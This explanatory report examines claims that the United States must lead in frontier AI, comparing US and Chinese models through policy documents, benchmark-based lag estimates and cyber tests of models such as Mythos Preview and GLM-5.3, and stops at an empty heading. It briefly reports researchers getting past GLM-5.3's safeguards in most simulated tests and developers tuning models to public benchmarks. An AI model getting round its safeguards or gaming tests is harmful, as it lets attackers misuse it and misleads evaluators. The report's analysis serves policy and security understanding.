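# Whether the United States must lead in frontier AI, and what leading means for security and alliances

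## The claim that America must lead, and where it came from

US presidents of both parties have treated leadership in artificial intelligence (AI) as a condition of national security. Their argument is roughly that AI will shape military power, intelligence work and economic growth, that the country with the best AI will gain the most from it, and that China is the rival most likely to take the lead if America loses it. Officials have used this argument to justify limiting sales of advanced chips to China, speeding up military purchases of AI, and campaigning for other countries to adopt American systems. They have been much less clear about what the United States must lead in, and their answer has changed from one official document to the next.

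### Basic terms

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Older AI systems mostly did one job each, but a frontier model can write software, answer scientific questions and work through long tasks on a computer. The Biden White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines the term as a general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge of performance" on public tests or similar assessments. Because the system only has to be "near" the cutting edge, a Chinese model some months behind the best American one can still count as a frontier model.

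Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run a model. Training sets the model's parameters, or weights, the often hundreds of billions of numbers that determine how it responds. American companies can buy far more compute than Chinese ones. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, according to *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), a Brookings Institution scholar's April testimony to a House committee. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest a little over $53 billion in AI across three years.

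The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and users can reach the model only through the developer or its partners. Software does this through an API (application programming interface), which sends requests to the model on someone else's computers and returns the answers, usually for a fee. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $40 per million of output, and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max at $1.50 and $4.50. The developer also decides who gets access. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, mainly to organisations that pass its verification checks.

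Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, run them on their own machines and modify them. The developer cannot take back or repair those copies, and it never sees the data that users feed into them. Chinese labs have released many of their best models this way, while most top American models remain closed. However, Google, OpenAI and Nvidia have all released open-weight models, and the Chinese model Qwen4-Max is closed.

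In late 2026 the strongest models come from American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Which of them is first depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and finance. On Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall table in the third week of November and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led for building web pages, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The highest Chinese entry overall, Moonshot's Kimi K3, stood 22nd, though Alibaba's Qwen4-Max came ninth for web pages. Votes measure preference more than ability, but the research group Epoch AI also found American models ahead, using an index built from many benchmarks.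 Every frontier model from 2023 to at least the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models were about seven months behind on average. Other main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Tencent and Zhipu, which also trades as Z.ai.

### What official texts mean by leadership

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018, set out the claim at length in its final report of 2021. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they wrote that "we must win the AI competition" and warned of China's ambition to become the world's AI leader within a decade. They wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies ready to use AI by 2025, and recommended $40 billion of federal money for AI research and perhaps $35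 billion for chipmaking. The 15 commissioners included business executives, and technology companies stood to gain from spending on that scale. Some of the people who made the argument therefore had a commercial stake in it, though it may still be right.

The commissioners meant something broad by leadership. *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, a chapter of the NSCAI's report, proposes a national strategy with four parts: winning the contest for talent, promoting American innovation, protecting American advantages, and leading a favourable international order. The commissioners expected the country with the most resilient and productive economy to lead the world, so they would not have considered a better model enough. They proposed regular high-level talks between the American and Chinese governments and a "targeted disentanglement" of the two countries' technology sectors, rather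 than a complete break.

President Joe Biden's memorandum of October 2024 set three objectives: to lead the world's development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI, to use powerful AI for national security with safeguards, and to build an international framework for governing AI with allies. Biden said American success would depend on superior technology and "leadership in developing effective global norms". He also made the AI Safety Institute, a government body that the Trump administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the main contact for companies willing to have their frontier models tested before release.

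Three days after returning to office, President Donald Trump signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), an order that made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order defines artificial intelligence but not dominance. Trump left the details of the policy to an action plan, which he told his advisers to write within 180 days.

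That plan, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, appeared in July 2025. In it, dominance has three parts: America must have the world's most powerful AI systems, lead in putting them to use, and get other countries to adopt American models, hardware and standards. The third aim later produced a programme of AI exports to allies. The plan's introduction, which CNAS annotated in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), justifies that aim by saying that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and collect the economic and military benefits. Trump's preamble, which the Harvard Kennedy School quoted in its account of the plan, called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

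The body of the plan is more measured than the preamble. In the section on adoption, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House said the bottleneck was slow uptake within large organisations, more than a shortage of models or tools. It also said open-weight models could have "geostrategic value", because businesses and researchers around the world might standardise on them. Both points count against the idea that leadership depends only on having the most powerful model.

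On June 5, 2026, Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) for the military and intelligence agencies. It treats leadership as a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over every adversary, to be gained by quickly giving soldiers and analysts the newest commercial models. Trump gave the agencies 120 days to change their buying procedures so they could buy the most advanced models from several vendors. He also rescinded Biden's 2024 memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting fast adoption first. That is a fair account of the emphasis, but it can be overstated, because Biden had also warned that moving too slowly risked losing ground to competitors, and Trump's memorandum still orders testing and holds commanders responsible for lawful use.

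Throughout these five years, officials have compared the United States with foreign rivals, above all China, and held that falling behind would be dangerous. They have come to put less weight on shared international rules and more on adoption at home and abroad. Some of this contrast comes from the texts' different purposes, since NSPM-11 covers national security agencies and would have dealt less with diplomacy under any president. In all the texts, officials asserted that a lead brings security more than they argued for it. Biden's memorandum comes closest to an argument, saying that leadership makes military and intelligence applications possible, feeds economic growth, and helps the country avoid being surprised by a rival's breakthrough.

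### China's stated aims

China's State Council, its cabinet, published the New Generation AI Development Plan in 2017, which aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. This ambition worried Schmidt and Work, and on its face it is the same as America's.

Chan, by contrast, told the House committee that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that makes the rest of the economy more productive. He said they are not aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can match people at most intellectual work. On his account, both the 2017 plan and the more recent "AI Plus" initiative are programmes for putting AI into manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, scientific research, education and government services. Economists call this spread of a technology into everyday use diffusion. He says Beijing's other priorities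 are cheaper and more efficient models, robots and other physical uses of AI, and a chip industry that foreign governments cannot cut off. China's military and security agencies have also long been interested in AI for both defence and attack.

Some of the evidence on the other side comes from Chan, who noted that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI. *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026* (Shen, 2026) reported that Zhipu's founder told Elon Musk in June 2026 that China would match Anthropic's best model, Claude Fable 5, by the end of the year. No Chinese lab had done so by late November, according to Arena's user votes. Fable 5 had 1504 points, Kimi K3 had 1488 and Zhipu's GLM 5.3 had 1482. A founder with models to sell has good reason to sound optimistic in public, but a company that sets itself this target is plainly trying to reach the frontier, whatever ministries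 in Beijing would prefer.

It is harder to distinguish what Beijing wants from what it can currently do. Chan attributes the emphasis on efficiency and adoption partly to policy and partly to scarcity, because American export controls (legal limits on selling technology abroad) and thinner funding keep Chinese labs short of compute. A government that cannot win on scale will naturally emphasize other contests. If Chinese chipmakers close part of the gap, Beijing might decide that it cares about AGI after all, and the 2017 goal would not rule that out. The evidence therefore supports Chan's account of what China is doing now better than it supports any forecast of what China would do with more chips. There is also a dispute over whether American talk of a race pushes Beijing towards one.

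### Three questions inside one claim

"America must lead in AI" sounds like a single proposition, but it runs together three questions that can have different answers.

The debate over whether the United States must lead in AI is about what a country with very good models loses by being level with a rival or a few months behind. Nobody in the debate seriously proposes that a great power do without strong AI. Defenders of the official position that America must lead have to show that being first brings an advantage beyond having very good models, for instance because the leader can find and exploit weaknesses in software before others can repair them.

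Whether America is first in AI depends on the measure. American companies are ahead in model capability and in compute. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share open models. China also added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, while American AI companies complained of an energy bottleneck. The White House compared the AI contest to the space race, which had a finish that everyone could see. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council objected in 2025 that if Americans don't know where this race is going, they will find it hard to say when they have won it or whether winning was worth it.

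Dependence on foreign AI means relying on a foreign supplier that would be costly or slow to replace. American companies build on Chinese open-weight models; Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, has said that the company's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. America's allies rely on closed American models, and Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) points out that governments worried about their sovereignty may find a downloadable Chinese model more attractive than a contract with an American provider. In NSPM-11, Trump addressed the danger of dependence for American forces by ordering agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can switch off or secretly alter an AI system that American personnel depend on. Allies might reasonably want the same assurance from Washington.

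Whether a country leads in AI is also a separate question from whether it depends on others. Even well behind the frontier, a country can run an open-weight model on its own computers without needing anyone's permission to keep using it. A country at the frontier can still be badly exposed. In 2021, when the United States led most AI indexes, Schmidt and Work pointed out that a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, made the vast majority of the world's most advanced chips.

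## How an AI lead is measured

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. One reason is that people mean different things by a lead. A country can lead by having the best models, the most compute, the widest use of AI at home, the most foreign users, or the armed forces that use AI most effectively. The United States does not clearly lead in all five.

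### Five kinds of lead

American models are the most capable. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind, though a few put them only weeks behind.

The United States is also well ahead in compute. Investment figures are the easiest to compare. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). That ratio of 23 to one exaggerates the difference, because a lot of Chinese funding comes through the state and isn't counted in the private totals. China also generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian accepts that cheap power helps China run less efficient chips, but points out that it can't replace the advanced chips and memory that Chinese labs lack.

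It is much harder to say which country leads in using AI domestically. China probably leads in industrial robotics. It installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, which is decent evidence of a lead in factories. However, many industrial robots work without any frontier model, and a count of robots leaves out offices, hospitals and government departments. China's large shares of the world's AI patents and papers measure research, which may not turn into use. Qian also warns against treating Beijing's published ambitions as achievements, and that warning applies to the "AI Plus" programme.

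Which country leads in foreign users depends on what is counted. China's lead in Hugging Face downloads is weak evidence, because one person may download a model and never run it, while a hosting company may download it once and serve thousands of customers. The count also leaves out closed American models. When CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones in September 2025, it found that DeepSeek trailed in adoption but that its products were helping to drive a rapid rise in the global use of Chinese models. Models that score better on tests aren't always downloaded more. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking beat OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss on most of the tests that CAISI ran in November 2025, yet a month after release it had less than 5% of the downloads that gpt-oss had at the same age.

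Military use is the hardest to compare, because both governments keep most of it secret. There is no good public figure for it, so any claim about which country is ahead is a guess. Documents such as NSPM-11 show what Washington has ordered its agencies to do, but not how soldiers and analysts use AI every day. The country with the better model may not lead in military use, since its army can be slow to buy the model or bad at using it.

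That leaves model capability as the one kind of lead with a serious body of measurement behind it.

### Turning many tests into one score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Ranking models by their average benchmark score is crude, because easy tests count as much as hard ones and models are often scored on different tests.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on more than 45 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Kimi K2*, gets around this with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. Examiners use it to estimate how able each pupil is and how hard each question is at the same time. Epoch treats models as the pupils. Each model gets one number for ability. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, which is the ability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise as ability passes that point. The expected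 result is then

expected score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A computer searches for the set of numbers that comes closest to reproducing all the known results at once. As scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains, this lets Epoch place a model that has skipped some of the tests, and it takes account of how hard each test is. The scale itself is a convention. Epoch pinned it down by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

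CAISI uses a simpler version. It looks at individual questions instead of whole benchmarks and leaves out the slope, so the chance that a model solves a question depends only on the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. It weights five fields equally: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its scale, each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten.

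In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had seen. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A gap of 460 points multiplies the odds of success by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time. This large difference is an average over very uneven results. On a set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 got 97% and GPT-5.5 got 100%. On PortBench, which asks models to rewrite software tools in another programming language, they got 44% and 78%. Both indices describe a model by a single ability, which works less well the more its performance varies across tasks.

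### Turning the score into months

Points on an invented scale mean little to policymakers, so evaluators convert them into a capability lag, which is the time between one country reaching a level of ability and the other reaching it.

Epoch AI measures the lag between Chinese and American models for each day since 2023. It takes the best Chinese model available that day and finds the last day on which the leading American model was no better, counting scores within one point as equal. The time between the two dates has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

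Under this method, if Chinese labs release nothing new, their lag grows by a day every day, then drops suddenly when a better model comes out. Epoch's average covers the whole cycle, but an estimate made on the day of a big Chinese release measures the lag at its shortest. A release-day lag of five months therefore does not prove that the seven-month average has shrunk.

CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading US models. It found the model roughly as capable as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old, and the trend lines it fitted to each country's best models were about as far apart. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months by release date.

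Even when analysts agree on an index, they can convert a gap in scores into months in different ways. Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares the best open-weight models with the best closed ones between January and late May 2026. The leading open-weight models were mostly Chinese, so the result is also relevant to the contest between countries. The average gap was eight points, and the average lag was four months. But Epoch AI also calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace a gain of eight points should take almost seven months.

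Most of the discrepancy comes from how Epoch AI decides that one model has caught up with another. Benchmark scores are noisy, so Epoch randomly resamples its data many times and recalculates the index each time. It counts an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of these reruns. A model can meet this standard even if it is probably somewhat worse. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the lag grew from four months to six.

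The rest comes from the choice of starting date. A trend line assumes that the frontier rises a little every day, but it actually stays flat and then jumps. Epoch measures the lag from the last day before the frontier moved out of the trailing model's reach, which can be weeks or months after the release of the frontier model it has matched. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 on its release on April 20, 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on November 18, 2025, with 153.5, so on the strict standard Kimi was about five months behind. If the reruns can't reliably separate the two models, the lag is counted from a later date and is shorter.

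Epoch describes eight points as similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Eight points can therefore reasonably represent a lag of anywhere from four months to more than eight. None of these figures is wrong, but a lag is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured, and the difference between two groups' figures does not show a trend.

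### How Stanford found the gap closed

In April 2026, while CAISI was measuring an eight-month gap between American and Chinese models, Stanford University reported in its annual AI Index that the gap had "effectively closed". According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, Stanford's evidence was that the two countries had swapped the lead several times since early 2025, and that Anthropic's best model led by just 2.7% as of March 2026.

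This percentage comes from Arena's user votes. The best American model had a rating of 1,503 and the best Chinese model had 1,464. Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two players matters. For a difference of 39 points, the stronger model's expected share of the votes is

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56.

Users would prefer the American answer about 56 times in 100, which is a real but small advantage. The 2.7% figure, which comes from dividing 1,503 by 1,464, isn't meaningful because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the expected results would stay the same but the American lead would fall to 1.6%, while subtracting 1,000 points would raise it to 8.4%.

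The Next Web compares the 2.7% with a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The comparison makes the convergence look spectacular, but it does not show how fast China caught up, because the 2.7% is based on a ratio of two ratings and the earlier gap is a difference in percentage points. The gap is still being reported as a percentage. In October, the state newspaper China Daily put it at "around 3 percent" in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

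Stanford's conclusion is defensible if it means that ordinary users had little reason to prefer the best American model. Most people ask chatbots for things that several models do well, and on such requests two models can be nearly tied even if one is far better at hard problems. But Epoch's index, which includes many hard problems, put Kimi K2.5 at 148 and GPT-5.4 Pro at 158 that same month, a gap of nearly ten points, or about eight months at the usual rate of progress. A company choosing a customer service bot might reasonably go by Arena, but the harder tests are more relevant to a government worried about scientific research or advanced engineering.

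### Kimi K3 and the models after it

The argument resumed on July 16, 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Axios covered it under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Kimi K3 had gone straight to the top of Arena's ranking for front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). In Arena's general ranking, it had passed Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, at 40% lower cost. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up, while Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks.

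An estimate of weeks can come from comparing models' test scores and release dates. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Fable 5 at 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59. The index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, combines nine tests of economically useful tasks. Anthropic had released Fable 5 just 37 days earlier, and OpenAI had released Sol just a week earlier. If Kimi K3 beats every model older than Fable 5, it seems to be about five weeks behind.

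Kimi K3 did worse on harder tests. It solved about 39% of the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, while some American models came close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. In front-end coding, it beat Fable 5 by 1,679 to 1,631, which gives it an expected 57% of the votes. If the 39-point American lead in March amounted to a tie, this 48-point Chinese lead was hardly decisive.

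The blogger scaling01 used the early results to calculate an unofficial score of 155.5 for Kimi K3 on Epoch's index, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. That put Kimi K3 between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex from February 5 and GPT-5.4 Pro from March 5, a lag of four to five months. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that the lag was six months and thought it was at least four. He also noted that the unofficial score fell exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. If that is right, Kimi K3 continued a steady climb, even if it looked like a sudden leap when it was released.

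In August, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 caught up with Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, where both scored 60 against 63 for Claude Opus 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* accepts the scores but suggests that the model may be narrower than its American rivals. Z.ai can concentrate on a few valuable uses, while OpenAI and Anthropic have to satisfy all kinds of customers. By late November, opinion of Chinese models had worsened. Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that they might fall as far as nine months behind, and cited an Epoch estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind.

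| Chinese model | Estimate by | Basis | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best available each day, 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | Epoch index | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | Item response, five fields | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | Closest American model by release date | About 6 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6, or 2.9 by trend line |
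| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01 | Unofficial Epoch score | 4.4 to 5.3, or 6.1 by trend line |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Epoch AI, cited by Ahmed | Epoch estimate | 6 to 7 |

The two rows for Kimi K3 from scaling01 show most clearly how much the choice of tests matters. The same person applied the same reasoning to the same model and got a lag three or four times as long on one index as on the other. More than half the weight in the Artificial Analysis index went to agent tasks and short coding problems, which are among the things Chinese labs do best. The broader indices agree fairly well on a lag of between four and eight months, and I would trust that range more than any single figure within it.

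All these figures are backward-looking, measuring how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. A government planning ahead would rather have a forecast of when Chinese models will match today's American ones, and that lag can be longer. By extending the trend lines, scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview around March 2027. That would be 11 months after the model's launch in April 2026, nearly twice the backward-looking lag on the same trend lines.

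### Where the measurements can mislead

Developers can tune their models to well-known tests, deliberately or not, and their scores then rise faster than their usefulness. Epoch thinks open-weight developers do more of this, since their models tend to do worse on private tests than closed models do. DeepSeek's V4 was level with American models about two months old in the company's own results, but eight months behind in CAISI's, which include tests DeepSeek had not published or could not have seen. Z.ai likewise placed GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on the unpublished PortBench. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for Kimi K3, of which 24 concerned images or agent tasks. None of the 35 covered demanding mathematics or long documents.

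Secret tests are the obvious remedy, but outsiders can't check them and have to trust the tester. CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which has an interest in showing American models ahead. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda, and notes that its chart shows a widening gap where the Artificial Analysis index shows a steady one. The suspicion is fair, but there is some evidence against it. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one public science test, which makes a faulty setup unlikely. Two months later it reported a smaller lag for GLM-5.2, which would be odd if it wanted to make China look bad. The developers and China Daily also have interests at stake and deserve at least as much suspicion.

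The indices also change their methods, which makes scores from different dates hard to compare. Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index in July and 60 in August. By late November, after Artificial Analysis had changed its method, the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored only 47, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Ahmed. Comparing these scores directly would suggest that Moonshot's models had got much worse in four months and that the American lead had grown from three points to 18. Some of that growth may be real, since Anthropic released new models in the meantime, but scores from before and after the change can't show how much.

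Finally, evaluators mostly measure what companies have released. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before its launch, and American labs have held models back for safety and commercial reasons. Epoch therefore thinks its estimate of how far open models trail closed ones may be too low. It is unclear how much this matters. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored 80% on PortBench, barely above the 78% of GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, although its advantage in cybersecurity was larger. Chinese labs can hold models back too. Z.ai, for example, delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability. Comparing released models shows what each country's customers can use. The gap between the best systems inside American and Chinese labs could be wider or narrower, and outsiders have no reliable way to measure it.

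## How a lead could become cyber and military advantage

Hacking is the best test of whether being first in AI brings security, because much of the sequence described in the argument for a lead has already happened once. Vulnerabilities are mistakes in software that let an outsider read private files or take control of a machine. An exploit is a working attack on a vulnerability, and a patch is the repair. The argument is roughly that an American lab builds the first model that can find vulnerabilities and write exploits largely by itself, and gives early access to its government and to the organisations that maintain important software. They patch the flaws it finds, or an intelligence agency keeps some of them secret to use against other countries. Some months later a rival has a model just as good, but by then the easy targets are gone.

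Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview followed this path in the spring and summer of 2026. Much is publicly known about the patching, but almost nothing about any spying. CAISI tested the model with its system-level safeguards switched off, so at least one government body knew what it could do, but that testing doesn't show that anyone used the model to attack a foreign network.

### What defenders got from early access

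On April 7, 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing that offered up to $100 million of free use. Meanwhile, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, had tested the model on two simulated computer networks. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both. It finished a 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts. It also finished an attack on an industrial control system, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts.

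Glasswing's partners used Mythos to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic research post. Mint's *Chinese startup claims it can match Mythos level performance* reports that Mythos found 271 vulnerabilities in an early version of the Firefox browser, and one in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) adds that Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April than in all of 2025.

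An outside review is useful because Anthropic sells the model and uses the episode to argue for tighter chip controls that would hold back its Chinese competitors. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them as separate skills. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting them, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. The evidence for its skill at finding them is much weaker. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but the model may not explain the whole rise, because those organisations had also just received a great deal of free computing and a reason to look for flaws. The startup AISLE claims that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

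The curl library, a widely used piece of networking code, is the best counterexample. Its maintainers had reportedly run several AI scanners over it before Mythos Preview, which found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the earlier tools. But partners elsewhere praised how few false alarms it raised, and Epoch AI thinks this may be its main practical advantage in finding flaws, since a person has to check each report.

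The case that America must be first is weaker if most of the benefit came from the money and attention, because a country with slightly older models could have had most of that benefit by spending the same amount. Only the leader could get the jump in exploit-writing ability. That jump helps defenders less directly, by letting them prove that a flaw is real and decide which flaws to fix first.

Patching is also an odd way to gain an advantage over a rival, because a repair to common software protects everyone who installs it. A fix to Firefox, for example, also protects users in Beijing. An intelligence agency that wants to exploit a flaw has to leave it unpatched, at home as well as abroad, and hope that nobody else finds it. The leading country can decide whether to patch or exploit each flaw, but it can't get the benefits of both from the same one.

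### How long the head start lasted

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that by July the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-month estimate comes from 70 short tasks, on which Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability comparable to that of Opus 4.6. The seven-month estimate comes from AISI's simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than tasks.

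The gap in ability can stay the same or grow even as the lag in months shrinks. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a frontier model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a leader four months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long (2 to the power of 4/4.7), and a leader seven months ahead can handle tasks about 2.8 times as long. This conversion is rough because AISI measured the lag and the doubling time on different sets of tests, but it shows why a few months can matter more in a field that is moving quickly. Mythos Preview later exceeded that trend.

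Moonshot's Kimi K3 did very well on website design in July, but much less well at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on ExploitBench, a set of 41 vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The most serious result is running code of the attacker's choice, which the best American models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities and Kimi K3 on none. On the simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, although it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

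The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the model's hacking scores may be weak because Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers, as a US official had alleged. Anthropic blocks Claude from answering requests for advanced attacks, so those skills would have been missing from the copied material. The scores fit this explanation, but they would also fit a simpler one, that Moonshot didn't put much effort into the model's hacking skills.

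Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and said it had trained the same base model as GLM-5.2 in longer and more varied task environments. In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (14%), according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Chance could easily explain a difference this small. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and wants governments to worry about open-weight models, but Zhipu's own results also put the two models close together. Zhipu reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, which also gives credit for partial progress, and CAISI had given Mythos Preview 57.2% in July. The two setups may have differed, so the comparison is only approximate.

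By August, however, Mythos Preview was no longer the best American model. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that Zhipu itself scored Mythos 5, from June, at 78% on ExploitBench. In a two-hour test, Mythos 5 completed 181 attack-development tasks to GLM-5.3's 105. The two tied only on CyberGym, where Epoch AI considers scores too close to the maximum to distinguish strong models well. The security firm Irregular also found a large gap. GLM-5.3 completed three of its 13 attack scenarios, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate, slightly different assessment.

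CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the American frontier in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* found a longer lag using Epoch AI's index of hacking tests. For the defenders in Glasswing, the release dates are more useful than either estimate. They got Mythos Preview on April 7, and Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.3 publicly about two weeks after August 14, so they had a little under five months. Anthropic had longer, since the economics blog Noahpinion dates the end of Mythos Preview's training to January, seven months before GLM-5.3. A government with access from the first day could have used all seven months, whereas outside defenders missed about the first three.

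The end of the head start also involved more than two governments. Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights, so criminals and smaller states got them at the same time as everyone else. Fasano and colleagues got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique, while the same techniques failed against Claude. They acknowledge that defenders can use the model too. A small software team that Anthropic had not invited into Glasswing was arguably better off once GLM-5.3 came out, and Zhipu emphasized this in its launch.

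### When patches give flaws away

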